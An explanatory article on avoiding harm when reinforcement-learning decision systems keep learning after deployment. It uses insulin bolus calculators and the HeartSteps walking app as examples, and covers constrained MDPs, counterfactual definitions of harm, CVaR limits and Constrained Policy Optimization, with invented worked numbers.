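# Avoiding harm when decision-making systems keep learning after deployment

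## What does it mean for a decision-making system to learn while it is in use?

Some software makes a series of decisions about the same person or process. An automated insulin system adjusts a dose every few minutes, a phone app chooses several times a day whether to suggest a walk, and a coding assistant makes repeated edits to the same program. Each decision can change the situation for the next one. Engineers often build such systems with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which software improves its choices by trying actions and scoring the results. This learning can happen before release, in a simulator or on old records, during deployment, when the decisions affect real people or equipment, or both. Learning during deployment lets a system adapt to a patient its makers never met, but it also exposes that patient to the system's mistakes.

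### A mealtime dose as a decision problem

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin and have to take it, including a fast-acting dose at each meal. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, and too much causes hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, which can lead to a coma.

Many patients calculate their insulin dose with a standard formula, described in *Advanced Diabetes Management Using Artificial Intelligence and Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*. It divides the carbohydrate in the meal by the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers, then adds a correction if glucose is above or below target. It also subtracts any insulin still acting from earlier doses, because insulin taken at breakfast may still be lowering glucose at lunch. If a patient eats 70 grams of carbohydrate, one unit covers 10 grams, glucose is on target and no earlier insulin is still acting,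 the dose is 7 units.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a version of this calculator that learns and tested it on simulated patients. Ahmad, Beneyto and colleagues (2024), in *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems*, extended the idea to meals that the patient does not announce. The 2020 design is simple enough to show all the parts of the problem.

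The state is the information about the situation when a decision is due. Here it consists of recent glucose sensor readings, the carbohydrate in the meal, the time, and the insulin still acting. The action is the dose. Zhu and colleagues' software sets the dose by multiplying each of the three terms in the standard formula by a factor between 0.2 and 2. If all three factors are 1, the dose is the same as the ordinary calculator's. A policy is the rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state.

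The reward is the score for one step. Every glucose reading after the meal earns 0.5 if it lies between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the target range. A reading from 180 to 300 earns −0.8, and one from 30 to 70 earns −1.5. The reward for the dose is the average over the readings up to the next meal, or over five hours if the next meal comes later than that. In one comparison a dose that kept glucose in range 58.3% of the time scored slightly worse than a dose that managed 53.3%, because it caused more hypoglycaemia. Somebody chose those penalties, and a different choice would have trained a different policy. (Putting harm inside the reward is itself a choice, and formal definitions of harm differ over it.)

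A reward covers one meal. The return is the total over a sequence of meals, usually with later ones counting for less:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots$$

$R_1$ is the reward after the first decision, $R_2$ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. For example, let $\gamma = 0.9$ and consider two possible breakfast doses, with invented rewards. The larger dose keeps glucose in range all morning, for a reward of 0.5, but leaves enough insulin in the body to push glucose low after lunch, for a reward of −0.5. The smaller dose gets rewards of 0.3 and then 0.4. Over the two meals, the return is 0.05 for the larger dose and 0.66 for the smaller one.

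A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model for problems of this kind. In an MDP, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still affects what happens next. For example, the state accounts for earlier insulin doses by including the amount of insulin still active in the body. The state in the 2020 design leaves out exercise, which also affects glucose, so the model fits a real patient only roughly.

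A bandit is a simpler decision problem that doesn't model how actions change later situations. If the designer treats each meal as a bandit problem, lunch is left out of the calculation and the larger breakfast dose scores higher, at 0.5 against 0.3. Designers make this simplification knowingly because a bandit needs far less data. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes HeartSteps, a phone app that sends walking suggestions. For its second and third deployments, the designers gave each participant a separate bandit algorithm, since a few noisy observations per person would have made a full MDP too erratic. To partly compensate for ignoring later effects, they added to each reward an estimate of future benefit, which they had calculated from the first deployment's data.

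### Why the system has to vary its actions

Suppose the calculator gives 7 units for every 70-gram breakfast that starts from the same readings. After a year, its records for that situation hold hundreds of outcomes for 7 units and none for 6 or 8. Doses vary across meals, but large doses always go with large meals, so nobody can use the records to separate the effect of the dose from the effect of the food. If a system never varies its actions in a given situation, its records can't show what the alternatives would do.

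Exploration means choosing actions partly to learn their effects. In its simplest form, the software usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. The first HeartSteps deployment randomised every decision about whether to send a participant a suggestion, using fixed 60–40 odds, and researchers compared step counts over the following 30 minutes. The policy did not learn during that trial, but the researchers analysed the data afterwards and used them to design the next version.

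Theorists measure the loss from exploration as regret, the return a system gives up by learning instead of acting optimally from the start. For the insulin patient, regret includes every hour of high or low glucose that a perfect calculator would have prevented. Regret is a poor guide to safety. Gazi and colleagues point out that nobody can measure it in a real deployment, because that would require already knowing the best policy. They add that an algorithm with a good mathematical guarantee on total regret may still perform very badly at the beginning, when it has little data. The first patients can therefore bear most of the loss even when the total seems acceptable.

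### Who or what changes the policy

A system can respond to new readings without learning. The standard calculator gives less insulin when glucose is lower, but it will give the same dose for the same inputs next year. Learning changes the rule, so the same meal and readings now produce a different dose. The distinction is slightly less clear for language models, since some agents keep their parameters fixed while a growing text record of the interaction influences their next action. Formally, such an agent follows a fixed policy with a very long state.

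A locked policy changes only when its makers decide to release a new version. Gazi and colleagues give the example of a program that beat champion players at the racing game Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation and then ran it unchanged. They had a very accurate simulator, and the basic problem stayed the same from race to race, two conditions that are rare in medicine.

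With batch updates, the policy stays fixed while data accumulate, and then the makers train a new policy and choose when to release it. Between deployments, the HeartSteps team dropped suggestions that did not work, added sensors and changed the reward. For medical devices, a regulator shares in the decision. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) lets a manufacturer describe its planned changes in advance, along with how it will develop and check them and an assessment of their risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. Some batch updates can be released without a person stepping in. In the system that Zhu and colleagues proposed, phones upload patients' data to a server that can update the model,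 and the app fetches the new version automatically.

In online learning, the software repeatedly updates the policy from data produced while it is in use, without a person approving each change. The FDA guidance calls this "continuous learning". The iLet, an insulin system that FDA cleared in 2023, works this way. The user announces a meal as small, medium or large, and the algorithm adjusts over time to how much insulin that person needs. According to a device description hosted by Innolitics, the iLet's control algorithms "autonomously and continually adapt" to each individual. People made their decision earlier, when the manufacturer wrote the learning procedure and the regulator cleared it. Clinical trials also often require researchers to fix the learning algorithm in advance, because altering it midway could invalidate the results, but the policy it produces still changes during the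 trial.

### Four ways in which harm can arise after release

An exploratory action can cause harm directly. If the learning calculator tried a factor of 2 on the 70-gram breakfast, the patient would inject 14 units instead of 7 and could be in severe hypoglycaemia before the software had recorded one useful result. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues used random exploration only in the simulator. For the later stage, in which the software adapts to one person, they required the factor to stay below 1 when glucose is low and above 1 when it is high. This limit does not protect a patient whose glucose is normal before the meal, as in this example. Zhu and colleagues called it a simple constraint and suggested stronger ones for clinical use.

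An update can also make the policy itself wrong, even though every dose follows it as intended. Suppose a patient undercounts carbohydrate during a fortnight of travel. At three or four meals a day, that fortnight yields about fifty results. The patient's glucose runs high, so the update raises the doses. Once the patient is home and counting carefully again, the new policy gives too much insulin.

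A software fault unrelated to learning gives an idea of the possible scale of harm. In the phone app for Insulet's Omnipod 5 insulin pump, the dose calculator ignored a decimal point typed without a leading zero, according to FDA's recall notice. A request for 0.3 units could become 3, in the example that Fierce Biotech (2024) gave. Insulet's *Medical Device Correction* (2023) mentions two reports of adverse events and says that Insulet's own handheld controllers, which ran a different software version, did not have the fault. Insulet issued a corrected app in December 2023. A bad learned update would also reach phones through an app update, and it might be harder to spot than a tenfold error.

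An unchanged policy can also cause harm when patients or their surroundings change. For example, a patient takes up running and becomes more sensitive to insulin, so the dose that was right in March is too large in June. The change can also affect a whole population at once. HeartSteps began with sedentary adults in the American Midwest, moved to people with mildly raised blood pressure in the Northwest, and then to adults with obesity in the Southwest. Its designers used the earlier data each time but could not assume that new participants would respond like the previous ones. This kind of mismatch between training or testing and use is called distribution shift, and a locked policy cannot adapt to it.

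The remaining source of harm is slower. A policy determines which data exist for the next round of learning. Suppose that two episodes of hypoglycaemia after dinner, both caused by unusual exercise, lead the calculator to stop giving larger evening doses. It then gets no new results for larger doses that could correct the error, and the patient's glucose runs high night after night. Prompting apps have a similar problem because people annoyed by the prompts delete the app, and the next update learns from those who stayed. In the second and third HeartSteps deployments, the designers guarded against missing data on untried options by keeping the probability of sending a suggestion away from 0 and 1, so that each option kept appearing in the data. Gazi and colleagues note that this probably reduced the participants' benefit somewhat in the short term.

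Locking a policy usually stops exploration and automatic updates, but it also keeps the patient who took up running on the wrong dose. People disagree about whether this is a good tradeoff.

### Why a good result before release does not settle the matter

In simulations, the learning calculator improved glucose control and lowered the risk of hypoglycaemia. Among ten virtual adults, the average share of time in the target range rose from 74.1% with the standard calculator to 80.9% with the learning one, and time below the range fell from 5.5% to 1.9%. Among ten virtual adolescents, time in range rose from 54.9% to 61.6%, and time below range fell from 6.5% to 4.3%.

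But these figures cover 90 simulated days after the learning had finished. The software had first spent 180 simulated days adapting to each virtual person. A real patient would have to live through that six-month learning period, and the finished policy's results don't show how safe it would be. Zhu and colleagues also warn that simulated results may overstate the benefit, since real sensors give false readings and real people exercise and fall ill. Twenty virtual patients are also too few to tell us much about rare, severe events.

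Suppose a trial in real patients confirmed every number. If the policy were locked, the result would hold for as long as patients and their circumstances resembled those in the trial, but if it kept learning, the policy setting doses a year later would no longer be the one tested. Testing would then have to cover the learning procedure itself, across the many policies it might produce from different patients' data, including data from bad weeks. Regulators are still working out what that requires. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) covers medical devices that use machine learning in general, and cautions that adaptive models may need considerations beyond those it sets out.

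## How is harm defined so that an algorithm can avoid it?

Testing whether a learning system is safe requires a definition of harm that software can calculate. Designers usually start by choosing a cost, a number that measures harm at each step and is kept separate from the reward. For an insulin calculator, the cost of a dose could be the number of minutes glucose spends below 70 mg/dL between that dose and the next meal. Designers can then subtract these costs from the reward, cap their total, cap each one, or compare them with the costs another policy would have produced. These options can favour different policies.

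In this invented example, three dosing policies each run for ten days, which are equally likely and represent everything that can happen. The Frequent policy causes a 25-minute low after each of three meals every day. Occasional causes one 70-minute low after dinner on each of two days and none on the other eight. Rare causes one 200-minute low after dinner on one day and none on the other nine.

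| | Frequent | Occasional | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in target range per day | 18 hours | 16 hours | 17 hours |
| Average time low per day | 75 min | 14 min | 20 min |
| Longest low after one meal | 25 min | 70 min | 200 min |
| Chance of a low over an hour on a given day | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Average time low on the worst 20% of days | 75 min | 70 min | 100 min |

The last four rows all measure low glucose, and each puts the three policies in a different order.

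### Penalties and limits

The simplest approach subtracts the cost from the reward and maximises what remains:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(r_t - \lambda c_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over what can happen under it, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on each unit of cost. If minutes in range count as reward and there is no discounting, a weight of 1 favours Frequent, which scores 1,080 − 75 = 1,005. At a weight of 3, Rare scores highest with 960, and at 15, Occasional does with 750. The learning insulin calculator described earlier has a weight near 3, ignoring high readings, because one low reading cancels three readings in range. That weight favours Rare, the policy with the 200-minute low. A penalty never rules anything out, since enough extra time in range can outweigh any low.

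The alternative is a constrained MDP, in which the algorithm maximises return subject to limits on expected cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven common ways to write a safety limit, some of them stricter than a limit on an average. The most popular is a limit $d$ on expected total cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c_t\Big] \le d$$

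The cost has its own discount factor, $\gamma_c$. Without discounting, a limit of 30 minutes a day rules out Frequent, and Rare is chosen over Occasional because it gives more time in range. Any penalty weight between about 1.1 and 10 would have led to the same choice. But a clinician can debate a limit of 30 minutes a day more easily than the value of $\lambda$, which few people have a view on.

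This limit still allows a 200-minute low if it is rare enough. It also allows harm to fall on a few people. If the ten days were ten patients, Rare would leave one patient low for 200 minutes every day and the other nine never low, and the average would still be 20 minutes.

A limit at every step is stricter:

$$\Pr{}_\pi\,(c_t \le d_t) = 1 \quad \text{for every } t$$

If no meal may lead to more than 30 minutes low, only Frequent passes, although its patients spend the most time low overall. A weaker rule limits only the average time low after each meal, and Rare passes because its dinners average 20 minutes. To keep short lows from adding up, the designer can carry a budget from one meal to the next. Wachi and colleagues show that a firm limit on the total is equivalent to limiting each step, here a meal, to whatever remains of the budget. With a budget of 60 minutes a day, a patient who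 has been low for 25 minutes after breakfast and 25 after lunch has 10 minutes left for dinner.

Nobody can promise that an insulin dose will never cause a long low, because the patient may go for a run an hour later. Designers can instead limit the probability of a bad event:

$$\Pr{}_\pi\,(\text{at least one unsafe state during the period}) \le \delta$$

The chance of harm depends heavily on the length of the period considered. If each meal carries a 0.1% chance of a long low, and meals are independent, a patient who eats three meals a day has about a 67% chance of at least one long low in a year. A limit on the probability of at least one bad event is hard to build into an algorithm directly. A common substitute is to limit the expected number of bad events, which is never smaller than that probability. Keeping the expected number of long lows below 0.05 a year therefore keeps the yearly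 chance below 5%, though it makes the algorithm somewhat more cautious than the 5% limit requires.

A probability limit takes no account of severity beyond the threshold. If Rare's long low lasted 400 minutes instead of 200, its chance of a low over an hour would still be 10%. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, consider such limits well suited to a clear failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. Where the size of the loss matters, they use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst share of cases:

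$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

$C$ is the total cost, here for a day, and $\nu$ is the threshold that minimizes the formula. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.8 gives the average of the worst 20% of days. For Rare, the minimum comes at $\nu = 0$, where the formula gives 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 minutes. With a 400-minute low, it would give 200 minutes. A CVaR limit of 72 minutes would allow only Occasional, the policy with the highest chance of a low lasting over an hour.

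### No worse than the baseline

All these limits need a number from somewhere. A designer can avoid picking one by using the baseline policy $\pi_0$, the policy now in use:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[C]$$

An algorithm can make the same comparison on return, requiring the new policy to earn at least as much as the old policy, or baseline. At least one policy always passes, because the baseline itself does. But a bad baseline sets a low standard.

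Suppose the baseline calculator causes a 25-minute low after dinner every day and keeps glucose in range for 15 hours. The new calculator, Rare, passes a rule that compares average harm because its lows average 20 minutes a day, and it adds two hours in range. But on one day in ten, the patient is low for 200 minutes instead of the baseline's 25. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, reject this form of the rule because a learned policy can make up for new accidents in some situations by avoiding old ones elsewhere. They say a CVaR version has the same weakness because it also averages, though only over the worst cases.

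### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

The natural fix is to compare the two policies case by case. On this view, a person is harmed if they would have done better under the alternative. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account of harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned it into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*.

Richens and colleagues use the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A risky drug cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is equal, but half of those killed by the risky drug, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it, while the mild drug kills nobody. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer the mild drug, and a system that compares only survival rates cannot distinguish between the two.

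The harm from taking action $a$ in situation $x$, with outcome $y$, is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\;\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

where $\bar a$ is a default action, $y^*$ is an outcome it might have produced for this same person, and $U$ measures how good an outcome is for them. The maximum with zero stops one person's gain from cancelling another's loss. Benefit has the mirror-image formula, and average benefit minus average harm equals the difference in average utility. For the mild drug compared with no treatment that is 0.3 − 0, and for the risky drug 0.4 − 0.1. A system that subtracts even a small multiple of harm from utility will choose the mild drug.

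Avoiding harm differs from ordinary caution about risk. Richens and colleagues describe an investor with $80 in the market and an expected return of $100, give or take $100. Her software can scale the investment up or down, add a certain $10 through a trade, or cancel the investment and hand back $80. Software that penalises variance never takes the free $10, and it cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. If it penalises harm instead, it never lowers her expected return, because it isn't penalised for market losses that would have happened anyway.

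They also applied the formula to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. A slightly lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and lost only 2% of the effect. Harm here means that a patient's symptoms would have improved more without the drug. The calculation did not include side effects, so it leaves out much of what a psychiatrist would consider when lowering a dose.

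Their strongest claim is a theorem about objectives calculated only from what happened, including those learned from user feedback. Under mild assumptions, some change in conditions will make any such objective favour a needlessly harmful action, meaning that another action would do at least as well with less harm. Retraining does not prevent this. The theorem proves that such a change exists but does not show how likely it is to occur in practice.

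The result also depends on the default action. Almost any sensible insulin dose is a benefit compared with no insulin, but the same dose may be a harm compared with what the standard calculator recommends. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern proposed a rival definition that starts from a default level of wellbeing and considers every available action. Richens and colleagues object that this definition sometimes finds harm where there is none and is impractical except for simple models.

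Vaskov and colleagues applied the counterfactual idea to simulated vehicles, with braking as the main default. Their limit penalises the learned policy only for violations that it caused or made worse. This matters when a system takes over in a situation that is already bad. For example, an insulin calculator should not be penalised for low blood sugar that began before the first dose it calculated.

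In a tractor-trailer parking task, from starting positions where the default would have stayed safe, the policy trained to be no worse on average stayed safe 80% of the time, and the policy trained with the harm limit did so 94% of the time. A policy trained with a plain probability limit, and only from safe starting positions, also reached 94% but had more severe violations. On an easier task, driving a rover round a bend with uncertain grip, the no-worse-on-average policy and the harm-limit policy both reached 96%, while a policy trained with a limit on the probability of harm reached 99%.

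Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to learning from records of repeated treatment. They distinguish the harm rate, the share of people who do worse under action $a$ than under a reference action $a'$, from the harm value, the average size of the loss. The harm rate for people in state $x$ is $\Pr(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid x)$, where $Y$ is the outcome at that step. In the insulin example, compared with the baseline calculator, Rare does harm less often than Occasional (on 10% of days versus 20%) but does more harm on average (17.5 minutes a day versus 9).

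Li and colleagues open with an example of four patients who each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Surgery at both points gives the highest total outcome, 18 + 12 = 30, but in half of the eight decisions the patient would have done better on medication. Switching everyone to medication at the second decision lowers the total by about 3%, to 18 + 11 = 29, and cuts the harm rate from 1/2 to 1/4. The numbers were constructed to show this trade-off, and a real treatment might not offer one so favorable. Their algorithm looks for such trade-offs by subtracting a multiple of the estimated harm rate from each outcome.

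### Why individual harm usually cannot be measured

In the surgery example, the outcome of both treatments is known for every patient. Vaskov and colleagues could get the same information by running the simulator again with the same random events and a different policy. A real patient takes only one dose at a given meal, so nobody sees what another dose would have done.

A randomised trial does not show how many people a treatment harms. Suppose 60% of patients recover with a treatment and 50% without it. Among 100 patients, perhaps 50 recover either way, 10 recover only if treated, and 40 never recover, so the treatment harms nobody. Or perhaps 10 recover either way, 50 recover only if treated, and 40 recover only if left alone, so the treatment harms 40 people. Both cases produce the same recovery rates, so a trial cannot distinguish them, however many patients take part.

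Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, worked out the tightest range that the data can support. With recovery rates $p_1$ under treatment and $p_0$ without it, and nothing else known about the patients,

$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p_1) \;\le\; \text{share harmed} \;\le\; \min(p_0,\; 1 - p_1)$$

The upper limit holds because a harmed person must be someone who would recover if untreated but not if treated. In this case the range is 0 to 40%.

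Knowing more about the patients can narrow the range of possible harm rates. Suppose half have mild disease, and treatment raises their recovery rate from 80% to 90%. The other half have severe disease, and treatment raises their recovery rate from 20% to 30%. The overall rates are still 50% without treatment and 60% with it. But treatment can harm at most 10% of the mild group, since the other 90% recover with it, and at most 20% of the severe group, since only 20% would recover without it. The share of all patients harmed is therefore between 0 and 15%.

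Kallus tried the method on a French job counselling experiment that measured whether people had a job within six months. Moving people from a private to a public provider slightly raised the share who did. When he took into account what was known about the participants, the lower limit on the share harmed rose above zero. The change must therefore have left some people worse off, though he could not identify them from the data.

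To get a single figure instead of a range, Li and colleagues add assumptions. The records must contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and what followed. They must also assume how a person's outcomes under the two treatments are related, using a formula (a copula) that joins two separate distributions into one. In the Gaussian version,

$$\text{harm rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r' - r}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma\sigma'}}\right)$$

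where $r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the chosen action, $r'$ and $\sigma'$ are those under the reference action, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correlation $\rho$ describes whether people who would do well on one treatment would also do well on the other. No data can reveal it, because nobody receives both at once. If the new treatment is better by 1 point on average and both standard deviations are 2, the harm rate is 36% when $\rho$ is 0 and 13% when $\rho$ is 0.9.

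Li and colleagues recommend trying several values of $\rho$. They tested three values, along with three penalty weights, on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. Compared with a policy that ignored harm, their policies cut the estimated harm rate by 51% to 76% and lowered the outcome by 6% to 19%. However, they report a harm rate of 0.268 for the comparison policy at every value of $\rho$, which makes the check less reassuring because the formula depends on $\rho$.

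### Harm that the numbers leave out

A system can satisfy any of these definitions and still cause harm that the cost leaves out. In the insulin example, the cost counts minutes below 70 mg/dL, so a minute at a mild 65 counts the same as a minute at a dangerous 40. It also ignores high glucose, which over years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Occasional has the least time below 70 on average and the best CVaR, but its patients spend 7 hours and 46 minutes a day above the target range, compared with 4 hours and 45 minutes under Frequent.

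The obvious remedy is to add a second measure of harm with its own limit. But if patients may have low blood sugar for at most 30 minutes a day and high blood sugar for at most six hours, none of the three policies passes, and somebody has to relax a limit or find a better policy. Other harms, such as the worry of a parent who no longer trusts the pump, are hard to count at all. Li and colleagues' method scores each step with a single number, and they leave extending it to several outcomes for future work. Kallus also questions whether the measured outcome is the impact that matters.

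Discounting can effectively remove delayed harm even when the cost includes it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per meal, an episode of low blood sugar one month from now counts for about 40% of its full value, and one a year away counts for almost nothing. Chow and colleagues leave costs undiscounted in their version of the probability limit, arguing that in engineering a future threat is often as serious as a present one. Heavy discounting is even harder to defend when the harm cannot be undone.

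Comparing outcomes one step at a time can also miss delayed harm. The large breakfast dose described earlier keeps glucose in range all morning but pushes it low after lunch. Under Li and colleagues' definition, that dose does no harm at breakfast, because the morning went better than it would have on the smaller dose. At lunch, the definition compares only the possible lunch doses for a patient who already has too much insulin in the body. The low still reduces the total outcome, but the harm rate doesn't count it as harm from the breakfast dose. Vaskov and colleagues avoid this by comparing everything that follows an action with everything that would have followed the default. They simulated four or five steps ahead and used a learned estimate for the rest, which is easier to do for a lorry being parked than for a patient's kidney.

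Someone has to choose the cost and the limit, and the mathematics does not determine who. Wachi and colleagues take both as given. In the aripiprazole example, the researchers chose the weight on harm, reasoning that medicine demands a high ratio of benefit to harm. Patients may reasonably disagree with such choices. Someone who lives alone and can't feel their glucose falling might want a strict limit on long periods of low glucose, while someone with early kidney damage might accept more short periods of low glucose in return for fewer hours of high glucose. A manufacturer could let each patient set the limit within a range that clinicians and the regulator accept, but different limits can lead to different policies, and someone would have to check that all of them are safe.

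## How does an algorithm learn under a limit on harm?

Once somebody has chosen a measure of harm and a limit on it, an algorithm has to find the policy that earns the most reward without exceeding that limit. The usual method subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward and adjusts the size of the penalty until harm settles at the limit. The calculation is simple when the harm from each action is known. A learning system has to estimate that harm from data, and it may exceed the limit many times before it finds the right penalty.

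### A price on harm

The problem is the constrained MDP described earlier, for which the standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book. The algorithm looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected return $J(\pi)$ subject to $J_C(\pi) \le d$, where $J_C(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $d$ is the limit.

Suppose a hospital offers two treatments for the same illness. The aggressive one has an average reward of 10 and harms 20% of patients. The cautious one has an average reward of 6 and harms 5%. The hospital requires that, on average, at most 10% of patients are harmed. Each patient gets one treatment, so there are no later steps.

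Giving everyone the aggressive treatment breaks the limit, and giving everyone the cautious one leaves part of it unused. The best policy gives the aggressive treatment to a share $p$ of patients that uses up the limit exactly:

$$0.20\,p + 0.05\,(1-p) = 0.10, \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The average reward is then 7.33. The policy picks its third of patients at random. An ordinary MDP never requires random choices, but adding a limit can make them necessary. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that a problem with $K$ limits on long-run average cost never needs randomness in more than $K$ states.

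If designers know the whole model and it is small, they can find the best policy directly by linear programming. Otherwise they usually turn to the Lagrangian, which folds the limit into the objective:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a penalty weight like the one described earlier, except that the algorithm sets it. It lowers a policy's score for harm above the limit and raises the score for harm below it. When $\lambda$ = 20, the aggressive treatment scores 10 − 20 × 0.10 = 8 and the cautious one scores 6 + 20 × 0.05 = 7. When $\lambda$ = 35, they score 6.5 and 7.75. They tie at 7.33 when $\lambda$ = 4 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 26.7.

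That is also the best reward available under the limit. Altman proved in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that, under suitable conditions, the original problem and the one with a penalty for harm have the same optimal value. The penalty rate also measures how much reward would be gained by loosening the limit. Raising the limit from 10% to 11% would let 40% of patients have the aggressive treatment and add 0.267 (26.7 × 0.01) to the average reward.

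### Finding the price by trial

An algorithm that doesn't know the right price can search for it. It runs the current policy, estimates the harm, and changes the price in proportion to the gap between harm and limit:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ controls how fast the penalty weight on harm changes. The algorithm then updates the policy to suit the new weight and repeats. In the hospital example, the weight starts at 0 and $\alpha$ is 100. For simplicity, we assume that the algorithm measures harm perfectly and always switches to the treatment with the higher score.

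| Round | Price | Aggressive score | Cautious score | Treatment given | Harm | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | Aggressive | 20% | +10 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 6.5 | Aggressive | 20% | +10 |
| 3 | 20 | 8 | 7 | Aggressive | 20% | +10 |
| 4 | 30 | 7 | 7.5 | Cautious | 5% | −5 |
| 5 | 25 | 7.5 | 7.25 | Aggressive | 20% | +10 |
| 6 | 35 | 6.5 | 7.75 | Cautious | 5% | −5 |
| 7 | 30 | 7 | 7.5 | Cautious | 5% | −5 |

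Round 8 starts at a price of 25 again, so rounds 5 to 7 repeat forever. The algorithm uses the aggressive treatment in one round out of three, and harm averages 10%, as it should. But the algorithm reaches that average by alternating between a policy that breaks the limit and one that is stricter than necessary, without ever running the one-in-three policy.

With 100 patients a round, the aggressive treatment harms about 60 people in the first three rounds, when the limit allows 30. A smaller step size would keep the penalty on harm closer to 26.7 later on, but the penalty would take longer to get there. With a step size of $\alpha = 10$, the first 27 rounds would all use the aggressive treatment.

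### Who bears the average

Even the ideal one-in-three policy exposes a third of patients to a 20% risk, twice the limit. Before the random draw, each patient's risk is 10%, which meets the limit, but after the draw the clinician knows which treatment the patient is about to get. If the software selects patients by age or postcode instead of at random, the 10% figure no longer holds for each patient, because the same kinds of people always carry the higher risk.

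If the limit applies to the treatment each patient actually gets, it allows only the cautious treatment. Average harm then falls to 5%, and average reward falls from 7.33 to 6. Most of the methods below limit average harm, so they permit the first arrangement.

### Constrained Policy Optimization and its successors

When training uses an adjustable penalty for harm, only the final policy is sure to meet the limit. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues at UC Berkeley and OpenAI introduced a method of the same name (CPO) that aims to keep every policy during training within the limit or close to it. They called it the first general-purpose method to do so for policies such as neural networks.

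CPO does not carry a price over from one round to the next. At each update it looks for the best policy near the current one whose predicted cost is within the limit:

$$\begin{aligned}\max_\pi\;& \mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\\ \text{subject to}\;& J_C(\pi_k) + \tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d,\\ & \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta\end{aligned}$$

The advantage $A^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is how much more return action $a$ brings in state $s$ than the current policy would on average, and $A_C^{\pi_k}$ is the same comparison for cost. The objective and the cost constraint average these advantages over the states that the current policy visits. A very different policy would visit other states, making these averages unreliable predictions of its return and cost, so the last line caps the difference between the two policies' action probabilities at $\delta$. Researchers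 call the set of policies within this limit a trust region.

Achiam and colleagues proved that the new policy's cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute terms, that the new policy has in any state. CPO therefore limits the size of a violation at each update, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also describes it, without ruling violations out. The limit on their size can be very loose. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\delta$ is 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$. If the cost of a step is at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound is useless once $\epsilon$ passes about 0.07.

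In theory, a stricter version of the update would have met the limit every time, but its steps would have been too small to be practical. Achiam and colleagues used the trust region instead and added two precautions. If the policy goes over the limit and no nearby policy meets it, the next update only reduces the measured harm. They also increased the measured harm by a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

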